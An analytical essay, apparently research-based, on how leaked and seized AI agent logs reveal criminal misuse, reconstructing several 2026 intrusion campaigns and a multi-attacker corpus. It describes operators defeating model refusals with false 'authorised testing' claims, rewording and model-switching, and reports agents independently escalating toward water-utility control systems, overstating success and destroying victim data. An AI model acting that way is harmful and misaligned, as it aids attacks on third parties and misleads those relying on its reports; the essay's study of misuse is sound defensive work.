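# Leaked and Seized Logs as Evidence of How AI Is Misused

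## What these logs are and how they reach researchers

People who misuse AI systems leave records such as the prompts they typed, the commands an AI ran for them, and their messages to colleagues about it. Most of these records stay private, but some get out through carelessness, theft, police work or the AI companies' own reports, and researchers have begun to use those as evidence of how misuse happens in practice.

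In one case from 2026, the owner of a server discovered that an intruder had broken in and was using the machine to attack other companies. The intruder had put two AI agents on it, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent is an AI model that can run commands and use tools over many steps. Before cleaning the server, the owner downloaded the intruder's working directory and gave it to malware analysts, who describe it in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The directory contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used and the few requests that a safeguard had blocked.

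Those files are operator logs, which are records of what an operator asked an AI system to do or told colleagues about using it. An operator is the person or group directing the system towards some purpose, usually a harmful one in this literature. There are four kinds of operator log: agent session logs, internal group chats, the databases of consumer AI services, and the account records of providers, the companies that run AI models and can see how their accounts use them.

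### Four kinds of log

A session log is the file an agent keeps of one working session, with prompts, replies, commands and their results. The agent needs it to resume interrupted work. Claude Code writes its session logs as plain text into a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Anthropic warns in its documentation that anything that passes through a tool ends up there, including file contents and any password that a command prints. The program deletes these transcripts after 30 days by default, and a user can shorten the period to a day or switch transcripts off. Transcripts sometimes last longer than the default, and the OALABS directory still held sessions from months before the intruder got hold of that copy of Claude. Codex has a similar folder, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists a prompt-history file among its usual contents, if the user has left history on.

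In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) give the most detailed public account of such a file. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, gave it one task at a time, and compared disk images from before and after each task to see which files had changed. Every message in an OpenClaw transcript has a role (user or assistant) and a timestamp, and every tool call has a name, arguments and a matching result with an error flag. If the user wrote through the messaging service Telegram, the log can include the sender's display name, handle and numeric ID. Deleting a session in OpenClaw only renames the transcript file.

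These transcripts are less complete than they look. OpenClaw does not save the full context the model had at a given moment, and the transcript does not record edits that a user makes to files outside the agent. The model's "reasoning" is often a summary, because providers such as Anthropic and Google do not return the verbatim text. Researchers who count prompts can also overcount those written by humans, because when an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the instruction appears in the subagent's transcript under the role of user, although no human typed it.

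Group chats, a different kind of log, come from the private servers where ransomware gangs and fraud crews coordinate their work. They contain handles, dates, tasks, arguments over pay and sometimes a remark about an AI tool, but usually not the prompt itself. A member who writes that a chatbot produced a script may be boasting, and researchers can't tell from the chat alone. The chats do show who ordered the work and what colleagues thought of the result.

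Consumer AI services, such as companion apps and image generators, keep their users' conversations on their own servers or in rented cloud storage. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to the service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it also held business documents. A database like this mostly records ordinary use, so researchers have to search through it for misuse, and they will rarely learn what a user did with the output afterwards.

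Providers' account records tie prompts and replies to an account, and so potentially to a payment and a network address. They also hold the results of abuse monitoring, in which the provider detects and investigates accounts that break its rules. How far back the records go depends on the customer. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for business customers, some of whom have the option of keeping nothing. For individual subscribers, the period depends on a privacy setting and is five years if they let the company train on their data and 30 days if they don't. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of AI traces for criminal investigators, points out that usage and billing records may be the only evidence left when the model itself is out of investigators' reach.

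### What the logs leave out

Intent is the hardest thing to recover from the logs. The OALABS intruder told the agents that the attacks were authorised security testing, which is also what an honest tester would say. Cisco Talos, the network company's threat-research group, collected prompt logs from many operators and could not always tell attackers from honest testers. One Brazilian operator supplied a security company's report and worked on a test environment, as a consultant would, but later tried passwords against a shared server after acknowledging that the server did not belong to the target.

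The logs also give an incomplete record of outcomes. A session log shows whether a command succeeded, but not whether the attacker made money, because payments happen elsewhere. The OALABS sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies, and Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* notes that nothing in them confirms that the intruder earned anything. Talos found the reverse in a case of cryptocurrency mining on hijacked machines. Payment records from the mining pool proved that the scheme worked, but the recovered AI conversations did not connect the AI to the mining tools, so the presence of an AI agent on a criminal's server is weak evidence that the AI carried out the crime.

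Providers' records also miss some activity. When an operator runs an open model on a private computer, no provider has anything to record. One operator in the Talos collection met resistance from a mainstream model and switched to an uncensored one, which complied. The mainstream provider's records of that person would end at the refusal (when a model declines a request or a safeguard blocks it), so the safeguard would appear to have worked.

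Researchers can even mistake who was using the AI. The intruder in the OALABS case had stolen a software developer's Claude installation, so the same folders held both the developer's innocent web-design sessions and the attacks.

### How the logs get out

Much of the published material on agents became available because attackers exposed it by accident. An exposed server is one whose files anyone on the internet can read because its owner configured it badly. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes one attacker's open server, where Claude Code and OpenClaw were helping to run a mass break-in campaign. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports seven more, linked to affiliates of two ransomware gangs. The messages are chats with AI systems, not among gang members. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*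 (2026) reports that hackers also exposed the Talos material by accident. The finder, usually a security firm, decides what the public sees. It publishes excerpts and holds back the raw files, often for good reason, since they contain victims' names and working passwords. The firm also sells protection against such attacks and has little incentive to write up an unremarkable one.

In a breach or an insider leak, whoever took the data chooses what to release. That person may hold a grudge or want money, and can delete or alter messages first. For agent logs, Gruber and Hilgert point out one check: a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's separate runtime log but not in the transcript suggests tampering. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs after 24 hours, so the check requires a copy of the machine made before then.

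Breaches may be more common than public leaks suggest. Between July and November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique fake secret, such as a password, that went to only one provider, so any attempt to use the secret showed where it had leaked. In *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, Faisal (2026) reports that three providers had been breached without knowing it and that resellers of AI access were logging prompts. Copies of an operator's prompts may therefore exist in places neither the operator nor the provider knows about, and a thief may never publish them.

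Police can seize a device, and a court can order a provider to hand over records. Staeves and colleagues note that traces of use may be on the user's device, the service's server or both, so the two measures can complement each other. Investigators choose what to extract, prosecutors choose what to present in court, and a judge may seal some of it. The public often sees only a few prompts quoted in a charging document. Unlike the other routes, this one involves a defence lawyer, who has every reason to challenge a misread log.

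Finally, a provider can disclose cases itself, normally in a threat report, which is a public account of selected cases of misuse. Security firms publish threat reports too. The provider chooses the cases, writes the summary and keeps the logs. It can see far more than any outsider, but readers cannot check its interpretation of a case or look at the cases it left out.

Each of these routes introduces its own selection bias, meaning that some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. For example, logs from exposed servers over-represent careless operators.

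### Why red-teaming cannot stand in for logs

Much of what people believe about dangerous uses of AI comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs test a model by trying to make it do harm. A tester might disguise a request for malware in fifty ways and record how often the model complies. This helps developers fix the weakness, but the tester chose the goal, faces no risk of arrest and doesn't need the malware to work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anyone could use the content.

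A red team estimates something like $P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{someone tries})$. The amount of harm in the world also depends on how many people try and what they try, which testers have to imagine or take from their instructions. Those instructions matter a lot. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) varied the wording given to automated red-teamers and got different attacks and different harms.

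Testers can fail to anticipate much of how people will misuse a chatbot. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examined more than 17,000 messages to classroom chatbots that teachers had built and tested. The teachers' tests covered 91% of the patterns of desired use that later appeared, but only 26% of the adversarial patterns. People seeking homework answers differ from ransomware crews, and professional red-teamers are presumably better at this kind of testing than teachers. Still, the other 74% of adversarial patterns could be found only by looking at what users did.

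### What the evidence has to answer

Anyone studying AI misuse needs to know who does it, for what purpose, how often, how successfully, and with how much uplift. Uplift is how much more an operator achieves with AI than they would without it. The four kinds of log differ a good deal in which of these five questions they can help answer.

| Kind of log | Who? | For what? | How often? | With what success? | How much uplift? |
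|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session logs | Sometimes, through slips | Yes, in detail | For one operator only | Technical results, seldom money | Hints about skill |
| Internal group chats | Handles and roles | In outline | Within one group | Members' own claims | Members' opinions |
| Consumer service databases | Account details, if present | Yes, from prompts | Within one service | Rarely | No |
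| Providers' account records | Often the best available | Yes, while records last | For detected misuse of one provider | Rarely | No |

The column on frequency is weak because a rate can't be calculated without a denominator. The OALABS logs show ten blocked requests in more than 1,000 sessions, but they cover only one intruder and two models. Nobody can use them to estimate the share of all intruders who use AI, or the share of all AI sessions that are intrusions. A provider can at least count its accounts, but it only knows about the misuse it caught.

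Uplift is worse off still. Written out, it is a difference,

$$U = Y_{\text{with AI}} - Y_{\text{without AI}},$$

where $Y$ is what a given operator achieves, and a log can show at most the first term. Even the word is contentious. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it presumes that AI access makes people better at the task, which the evidence does not always support.

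Experimenters estimate the second term by giving AI to one group and withholding it from another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates such work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the results vary widely. A 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students found that GPT-4 had at most a mild effect on biological tasks, and the effect was not statistically significant. A 2026 study of 57 novices using much newer models found that AI made them about four times as accurate. The participants in these studies were volunteers doing assigned tasks, so the results don't carry over to working criminals.

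Logs can contain indirect signs of how much an AI helped. One operator in the Talos collection had an AI write software for flooding websites with traffic, and asked questions that showed the operator did not understand the code. The operator almost certainly could not have written it alone. But the AI's help has to be compared with the other options available, and someone who already controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions might have bought or copied a tool instead.

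## Three intrusions reconstructed from AI session logs

Session logs give the closest available view of how an attacker and an AI agent share the work of a break-in. Security firms used them in 2026 to reconstruct three campaigns: one against Mexican government agencies, one against at least 14 companies, and one by a ransomware gang called Aurora. In all three, falsely claiming that the attack was authorised was often enough to get the agent's help. The campaigns differ in how much the human operator did and in how much evidence there is, beyond the agent's own reports, that the attacks worked.

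### Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, published its first findings on this campaign on 25 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. According to Check Point, another security firm, the researchers discovered the campaign only after they recovered materials from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit attributes the campaign to a single unidentified operator. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes how this person asked Claude, in Spanish, to find vulnerabilities in government networks, write scripts to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft.

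VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists the figures from the April report. Gambit recovered 1,088 logged prompts and counted 5,317 commands that the AI executed, with 34 active sessions on victims' systems. It also found more than 400 custom attack scripts and 20 exploits, programs that each use a particular flaw. The campaign ran for about seven weeks, from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, so the operator averaged about 22 prompts a day.

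Dividing the commands by the prompts gives

$$\frac{5{,}317}{1{,}088} \approx 4.9,$$

or about five commands for each instruction. An operator who dictated every command would have a ratio of one. An operator who pointed an agent at a target and came back the next day might have a ratio in the hundreds. A ratio of five suggests someone who stayed at the keyboard, gave the agent a small job, read the result and then gave it another.

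That reading is rough, because the average doesn't show how much the prompts varied. Some probably asked for advice or a script and set off no commands, in which case others set off many more than five. Commands also vary in size. One might list the files in a folder, while another might launch one of the 400 scripts and do hours of work. Failed commands count the same as successful ones. If the 1,088 prompts include instructions that the agent wrote to its own subagents, the human typed fewer than 1,088, and the true number of commands per human prompt is higher.

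Gambit also reports that Claude accounted for about 75% of remote command execution, meaning commands run on other people's machines. If the 5,317 commands are that 75%, there were about 7,100 in total, and the operator or some other program ran the remaining 1,800 or so. The 75% doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions or the skill. The count would not include the decision to attack the tax authority, which mattered more than any single command.

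Check Point goes further and calls AI the "operational core of the attack". That seems fair for the hands-on work. It is harder to divide the planning between the operator and the models, but the operator relied on the models for that too. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told VentureBeat that Claude produced thousands of reports naming the internal systems to attack next and the credentials to use. The operator also kept asking Claude where else to find government identities and which other systems to target.

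The clearest example of the agent's initiative comes from a municipal water utility. Dragos, an industrial security firm, examined that part of the campaign separately. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* reports Dragos's finding that Claude had identified, on its own, that the utility's network led towards operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. Claude classed this as a potentially valuable target and looked for ways to reach it from the office network. The attack then escalated into an attempt to break into the control systems. The human attacker had not needed to know that such systems existed or why they might be worth attacking.

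The operator used OpenAI's models for different tasks. When Claude stalled, the operator asked ChatGPT how to move between machines inside a network and how to work out which credentials gave access to which systems. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* adds that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, helped analyse the stolen data. Gambit's April figures include 305 internal servers analysed through OpenAI's API, along with 2,597 structured intelligence reports. Simpson attributes about that many reports to Claude, but if they came from the server analysis, OpenAI's model wrote at least some of them. Either way, neither company's account records would have contained the whole campaign.

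Claude first warned the operator that the requests looked malicious. Later, SC Media reports, it flagged requests to delete logs and command history, a step attackers need but honest testers rarely take. The operator got past these objections. All 20 tailored exploits targeted flaws with CVE numbers, which means the flaws were listed in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. So Claude was probably matching known flaws to unpatched machines, even though SC Media describes the flaws as "identified by Claude".

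#### How many agencies, and how much data

Sources disagree on the number of victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counts ten government agencies and a financial institution, eleven organisations in total. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, counts at least ten agencies, including one financial institution. Gambit counts nine government organisations in its April report. The last two figures agree if the tenth victim was the financial institution. The simplest explanation for Paganini's higher number is that someone repeated "ten, including" as "ten, and". Gambit may also have revised its count between February and April.

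AI Era reports about 195 million taxpayer records and about 220 million civil records from Mexico City. Mexico has roughly 130 million people and its capital about nine million, so these figures must count database entries rather than people, presumably including companies, old records and several entries for the same person. The early reports put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. AI Era writes that the operator accessed the taxpayer records, while SC Media writes that attackers stole them. A session log can show that a database query succeeded, but proving that the whole database was copied requires the stolen files themselves or a record of the transfer.

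Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute both dismissed the report and say there was no breach, according to SC Media. An agency that has lost citizens' data has a motive to deny it, and may also not know about the loss. Gambit sells security services and benefits from a dramatic finding. Anthropic's response supports part of Gambit's account. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, on Schneier on Security, reports that Anthropic investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, which it probably would not have done if the prompts were invented. Anthropic could see the prompts and its model's responses, but these don't establish what data left the agencies' systems. Comparing the recovered files with the agencies' databases could settle the matter, but the agencies would have to cooperate.

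After the April report, VPN Central searched Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites for a post about the case and found none. Anthropic's position is therefore known through its statements to journalists, and OpenAI had published nothing to check against Gambit's account of what OpenAI's models did.

### The stolen Claude installation

In June 2026, OALABS Research described the second campaign, which was behind the hijacked server and its more than 1,000 agent sessions. The analysts had Claude write a tool to sort the sessions, and Claude's safeguards blocked several of the analysts' own requests during this work.

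The analysts put the sessions in chronological order and found how the intruder had obtained the agent. On 2 February 2026 the intruder broke into a rented server on which a software developer was using Claude, and two weeks later copied the entire server to another machine. The analysts can date the break-in because the intruder used Claude to carry it out, and Claude logged the work. The directory also held compressed archives of Claude installations stolen from other people, so the intruder probably did this regularly. HEAL Security notes that the copies included access tokens, the stored credentials that let a program use an account without a password. If those tokens still worked, the intruder's attacks would have appeared in Anthropic's records as the activity of the developers whose installations were stolen.

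According to Help Net Security, the intruder typically gave Claude only the name of a target and a two- or three-word instruction to look into it. Claude then researched which services the target exposed to the internet, identified possible vulnerabilities, wrote the exploit code, checked that it had gained access and collected the data. Codex had only a small part. After each success, Claude wrote up the intrusion in the format of a professional security test, listing the route it had taken, the credentials it had found and estimates in dollars of what the data might sell for. In one session it wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the breached companies by projected value.

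OALABS concludes that the attacker was unskilled and that the agent supplied the structure and technical execution the attacker lacked. The logs support this, though less firmly than the headline of "low-skilled attacker" suggests. People may give vague instructions because they don't know what to ask for, or because they have learned that the agent works well without detail. Experienced programmers give coding agents terse instructions too. The intruder's carelessness is better evidence of inexperience. The intruder used the same agent to edit a résumé with a full name on it, confirmed a home network address while investigating a suspected break-in, and left complete histories on a machine that someone else owned. But these are failures of secrecy, and a skilled hacker could also make them. The same details let the researchers form a view of who the intruder was, which raises privacy questions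 that go beyond this case.

#### Where the refusals fell

The logs contain ten blocked requests, nine in Claude and one in Codex, which OALABS calls policy violations. Claude and Codex had already helped the intruder find the targets, break in and take the data before most of these blocks, which came when the intruder asked how to make money from the data. HEAL Security also reports a second cluster of blocked requests, which targeted individuals and families.

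This pattern would make sense if the safeguards were testing each request against the intruder's cover story. Scanning a company's servers is a normal part of authorised testing, but working out how much the company would pay to get its data back is not, so that request was evidence against the cover story. Claude's objection to deleting logs in the Mexican case fits the same pattern. But these requests tend to come at the end of an attack, and the victims had already lost their data by the time the intruder asked about selling it. The intruder also got around the blocks by rewording the requests, and eventually received a list of options that included extortion, selling access to the breached networks, business email fraud and direct theft of funds.

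Nine violations in more than 1,000 sessions does not mean that under 1% of requests were refused, because a session can contain dozens of requests. One aim can also produce several blocks or none, depending on how the intruder rewords the request. The published total combines Claude's sessions with those of Codex, which was used much less and had a single violation. It is also unclear how many sessions were attacks. OALABS refers at one point to more than 1,000 attacker sessions, but uses the same figure for everything it collected, including the developer's web-design work and the intruder's job applications. A model that declines in ordinary prose, or does only part of a task without saying so, might not trigger a logged violation. Still, blocks were rare in this intruder's experience and did not stop the campaign.

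An OALABS analyst, a professional reverse engineer, argues against making models refuse more, because the safeguards already obstruct legitimate security work and attackers could switch to less restricted models. The models in the logs, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were already at least a generation behind the best available at the time. The analyst also doubts that humans could tell an authorised test from a real attack from the requests alone. This is a strong argument against blocking scans and exploit code more widely, but a weaker one against tightening the safeguards at the points where they did fire, since few honest testers need a list of companies ranked by ransom value. Stricter blocking there would have hindered defenders little, though it would have come too late to prevent the 14 breaches.

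The lack of recorded earnings could mean either that the intruder failed to make money from the data or that they made it through channels that didn't involve the agent. The section headings of OALABS's report include the theft of Bitcoin wallets and research into access brokers, who buy and sell entry to hacked networks, so the intruder was at least trying to make money. The dollar figures in Claude's reports don't settle the question, because they are a language model's guesses at what the data might sell for, written for someone who wanted to hear that it was valuable.

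### Aurora ransomware

The gang Aurora, which spells its name Aur0ra, began claiming victims in the spring of 2026. It encrypts an organisation's files, demands payment, and publishes victims' names on a leak site to pressure them. Gambit found 28 chat sessions on the gang's exposed server. The sessions were with the agent in Cursor, SpaceX's programming assistant, and the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reuters independently read parts of the files while they were still online. Its report, which Claims Journal (2026) carried, appeared on the same day as the analyses by Gambit and the Singapore-based firm CloudSEK.

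The Aurora operators did more of the work themselves than the attackers in the other two campaigns. They broke into each network themselves and gave the agent a password or an existing connection. The agent then set up the connection, mapped the network, worked out what a given account was allowed to do, searched for passwords and tried to gain wider privileges. The operators carried out the final step, launching the ransomware, themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* notes that they sometimes stated only a goal and at other times specified the tool to use or an attack plan to follow. The OALABS intruder, by contrast, left nearly every technical choice to Claude.

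Gambit found that most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt and went through several rounds of changes. Some eventually succeeded, and others produced only a report on what the agent had tried. The agent's tone gave little hint of these failures. Reuters describes cheerful messages full of emoji. In one, the agent recommended a well-known attack tool against a vulnerable machine and rated the chance of success "VERY HIGH". The agent also refused a handful of requests, according to Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, but the operator almost always found a way round the refusals.

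A later analysis by the security firm Sophos gives the agents a larger role. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that Sophos recovered Cursor files in late August and found agents moving through networks with little input from their operators. Sophos also saw models from xAI, the Chinese company Moonshot and Cursor itself, whereas Gambit reported only Claude. The operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, and Sophos thinks they may have added others as they moved from building tools to carrying out intrusions. Sophos may therefore have examined a wider or later set of sessions than the 28. The two descriptions of the agent are also closer than they seem, because an agent that fails, adjusts its script and tries again without help would look autonomous to one analyst and error-prone to another.

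Sophos also assesses with high confidence that, before any victim was involved, the group used AI to test whether its tools could evade endpoint detection (software that monitors company computers for signs of an attack), and then supplied associates with similar technology. If so, counting only the break-ins in which an agent took part understates AI's contribution, because attackers working without an agent may still have used tools that AI helped refine.

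#### Why the victim counts differ

Readers of the coverage could conclude that there were seven, ten, 17, 20 or 33 victims. Nearly all the differences arise because the organisations counted different things.

Gambit found that the operators used Cursor's agent against ten organisations between 8 April and 26 May. Infosecurity Magazine calls them victims, while The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) calls them targets. "Targets" is safer, since the agent often failed. Reuters counted at least seven firms that the hackers had broken into with Cursor's help, and identified six of them. It had read only portions of the chats, and those it describes end on 21 May, five days before Gambit's last date. Gambit also described a second cluster of eight organisations in six countries, which it attributes with medium confidence to an Aurora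 operator.

CloudSEK set out to describe everything on the server, whether or not it involved AI. Its report, *Caught in 4K*, follows a single affiliate, an attacker who uses a gang's ransomware in return for a share of the proceeds. The affiliate targeted more than twenty organisations between April and July. Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks Against More Than 20 Organizations* adds that the affiliate gained substantial access at 17 of them. Reuters, summarising the same research, wrote that the Aurora gang had claimed at least 20 victims, but that figure refers to the organisations this one affiliate targeted. Vali Cyber, a security vendor, cites public trackers that listed 33 victims for the whole gang by 2 September.

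| Count | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 | Reuters | Firms breached with the agent's help, six of them identified |
| 10 | Gambit | Organisations against which operators used the agent, 8 April to 26 May |
| 8 | Gambit | A second cluster, linked to an Aurora operator with medium confidence |
| More than 20 | CloudSEK | Organisations one affiliate attacked from April to July, with or without AI |
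| 17 | CloudSEK | Those among the 20 or more where the affiliate gained substantial access |
| 4 | CloudSEK | Those among the 20 or more that later appeared on the leak site |
| 3 | Sophos | Leak-site victims in whose networks agents had gained administrative control |
| 33 | Public trackers | Known victims of the whole gang by 2 September |

Gambit's ten and eight add up to 18, so its count may agree with CloudSEK's, but nobody has published a list that would show whether the same organisations are in both. Even then, agreement would not be independent confirmation because, as Markovic points out, both firms apparently worked from the same exposed directory.

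Leak-site numbers can also miss victims who pay quickly, because gangs usually name a victim after failing to get a ransom. CloudSEK found evidence of the kind of payment that leak sites miss. Using keys recovered from the ransomware, it viewed past ransom negotiations, saw a victim and the operator agree on a payment, and traced the money with help from TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. This evidence goes further than the OALABS case, which shows only that data was stolen, because it proves that the extortion earned money. However, it does not connect the payment to the AI agent's work.

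The lower counts are the relevant ones for AI misuse, but even they need qualification. Reuters could not establish how far the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether every breach led to stolen data and an extortion attempt. CloudSEK did not say how many of the twenty or more organisations in its count the affiliate had attacked with AI. The server held the operator's ordinary command history alongside the Cursor chats, so an analyst with both might be able to work out which steps of a single intrusion the human took and which the agent took.

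#### The speed estimate

Sela told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" because it let the hackers skip tasks they would otherwise have done by hand. Sela had read the sessions and knows how long such tasks usually take, so the figure is an informed opinion, but no one measured the difference by timing the same operators without the agent.

Even taken at face value, the estimate is smaller than it sounds. If the gain in speed is $s$, the time needed falls by

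$$\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

Working 30% faster saves 23% of the time, and working 50% faster saves 33%. (People also say "50 percent faster" to mean that a job takes half as long, which would be a doubling of speed. It is unclear which Sela meant.) The saving also applies only to the part of the attack that the agent handled. If work inside the network took half of an operator's total time, and getting in and deploying the ransomware took the other half, working 50% faster inside the network would shorten the whole operation by about 17%.

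The true effect could be smaller than this, because repeated failures take time, especially if a person has to read the output and decide what to try next. It could also be larger, because an agent can work while the operator sleeps or attacks someone else. The useful measure is then the number of victims per month, which could rise a good deal even if no single intrusion went much faster. Measuring only the attacker's time also misses the effect of speed on defenders, because an attack that finishes before anyone reads the alerts succeeds where a slower one might fail.

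### Checking an agent's account of its own success

In each case, part of the evidence that a break-in succeeded is the agent's own report of success. These reports are risky to rely on because agents misread results and tend to report progress to the person who asked for it.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a later investigation in which Gambit set out how it deals with this. Gambit used three sources of evidence. The first was the contents of the attacker's server, such as the stolen data. The second was damage that anyone could verify from outside, in this case card-stealing scripts that were still running on shops' websites or that web scanners had recorded earlier. The third was the logs and the AI's own claims.

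By that standard, the Aurora case is the best supported of the three, because a payment was traced, victims appeared on a leak site and a news agency read the chats itself. The OALABS directory contained tools and other files from the attacks as well as the agent's reports, but the public has to rely on the analysts' account of what those files prove. The Mexican case has the most detailed statistics and also the most serious dispute over whether some of the breaches happened. Precise counts of prompts and commands describe the attacker's activity but don't show whether a database was genuine or complete.

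The investigation of the online retailers also shows how quickly the human's role can shrink. The operator ran three open-source harnesses, programs that let an AI model issue commands and act on the results in a loop, and left them almost entirely unattended. Between 10 and 15 September 2026 they launched 105 attack projects, which compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. Gambit counted at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards taken from two companies, and estimates the cost of the attacks at about $25 a company. If that figure is per attempt and each project had one target, a successful breach still cost only about $100.

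Nobody supervised the agents closely enough to prevent accidents. The operator had instructed them in writing to clean up after themselves, and in at least one breach the cleanup destroyed the victim's data. A prompt log from such a campaign would contain few human instructions and would not show the operator asking for this damage.

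## Collections of logs from many attackers

When one team collects and reads logs from many attackers, it can compare how they work, which a study of a single break-in doesn't allow. Such collections also include attackers who failed or got little help from AI, whom a security firm would be unlikely to write up individually. Cisco Talos published the broadest analysis of this kind in August 2026.

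### The Talos corpus

The material comes from machines on which operators ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Cisco Talos sorted the activity into three categories. Some operators used AI to do the software engineering for malicious projects, others used it to run criminal operations on a larger scale, and many used it to look for vulnerabilities, sometimes legitimately. Talos describes about a dozen cases, whose operators wrote in languages including French, Turkish, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese.

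Talos calls the corpus "significant" but does not say how many operators, sessions or prompts it contains. It also does not explain how it searched for exposed files, which finds it discarded, or what rules its analysts used to categorize operators and rate their skill. It chose the published cases to show the range of what it found, so a type of operator with one case could make up 1% of the corpus or half of it. Readers also cannot calculate a rate from its statement that "most actors" talked the models into helping.

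The evidence varies widely between cases. Talos had 64 sessions from a Brazilian operator, five from a man running a bulk-mail business, and no conversations from a French-speaking credential thief, whose use of AI it reconstructed from configuration files and code.

Patterns that recur across unconnected cases are more useful, because they don't depend on how Talos sampled. The clearest is that operators often stated the result they wanted and left the method to the agent. The bulk mailer sometimes wrote only "u do it". A Chinese-speaking operator supplied goals, credentials and occasional hints while the agent took more than 4,200 actions across two sessions. The OALABS intruder also worked this way.

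### Four operators

The operator who wanted software for flooding websites with traffic first told the model it was for testing the defences of a home network. The model responded with some questions about the target and then built the tool. Later the operator complained that bots were not connecting, mentioned Android televisions, and asked for changes that made little sense for a home test. From then on the model objected repeatedly, and the operator kept insisting the devices were virtual machines.

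By then the model had provided the basic functions, so its refusals came too late to prevent the tool from being built. They still hindered this operator, who could not program and needed the model for every repair. Talos does not report whether the tool was ever used in an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes the operator as "eventually controlling" nearly 2,000 televisions, but Talos thinks the operator already controlled them. The magazine's wording implies that AI helped build a network of hijacked devices, whereas in Talos's account it wrote new software for an existing one.

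The bulk mailer planned to send real messages to tens of millions of old addresses and keep the addresses that accepted delivery. The messages posed as account updates from Tubely, a social site from around 2010. The model at first called this "phishing-adjacent", since many recipients had never signed up. When the operator replied that they were former Tubely users, the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for dataset names that referred to other companies. Talos checked the operator's claim against evidence outside the logs. It found forum and blog posts from 2009 to 2011 accusing Tubely of harvesting people's address books, and registration records that tied the old site to the same operator.

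Much of the work in these sessions went into repairing faults that the AI had introduced. Email providers check a cryptographic signature called DKIM to confirm who sent a message. The AI's system failed this check for the entire period the logs cover. Google's monitoring page showed a pass rate of 0.0% day after day, and Gmail eventually began limiting the mail. The system also queued far more messages than it could send, and a memory leak crashed its control panel. One report listed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, which the operator recognised as implausible. At one point the operator asked the AI to work out which of its own changes had caused the trouble, and when. Because so much of the activity was repair work, counting prompts or commands would overstate the operator's progress.

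The French-speaking credential thief exploited React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites. With AI, the operator turned published research on the flaw into a system that broke into servers and collected passwords and access keys. Its target list held 9,180 hosts, and file names in the output point to data from 54 targets. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{54}{9{,}180} \approx 0.6\%,$$

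but this is not a success rate. The operator's notes mention an original list of 90 million web addresses, and a progress file shows that a scan had reached line 18,222,511 of its input. The 9,180 hosts may be what remained after earlier filtering, in which case the share of all scanned addresses that yielded data was far smaller. It is also unclear whether the system attacked every host on the shorter list.

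Talos didn't have the conversations, so it could not tell who had the ideas. It found the operator's standing instructions to the AI agent and a list of 121 types of command that the agent could run without asking. These show that the operator meant the agent to work with little supervision, but not which parts of the code the agent wrote or how often a person had to step in.

The fourth operator mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and payment records proved the income. The attack needed little ingenuity, because most of the 814 reachable copies of the file-sharing program Deluge that the operator found had the default password. At the peak, 582 machines were mining. In the surviving chats, which are in Turkish, the AI repairs logins and schedules jobs on the operator's servers. The operator also asked about having several AIs work in parallel under orders sent by Telegram, but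 Talos found no sign that this ran. Talos suggests that AI helped make up for the operator's uneven programming skills. That may be true of the server work, but the chats don't tie AI to the mining or its tools.

### Telling authorised testers from attackers

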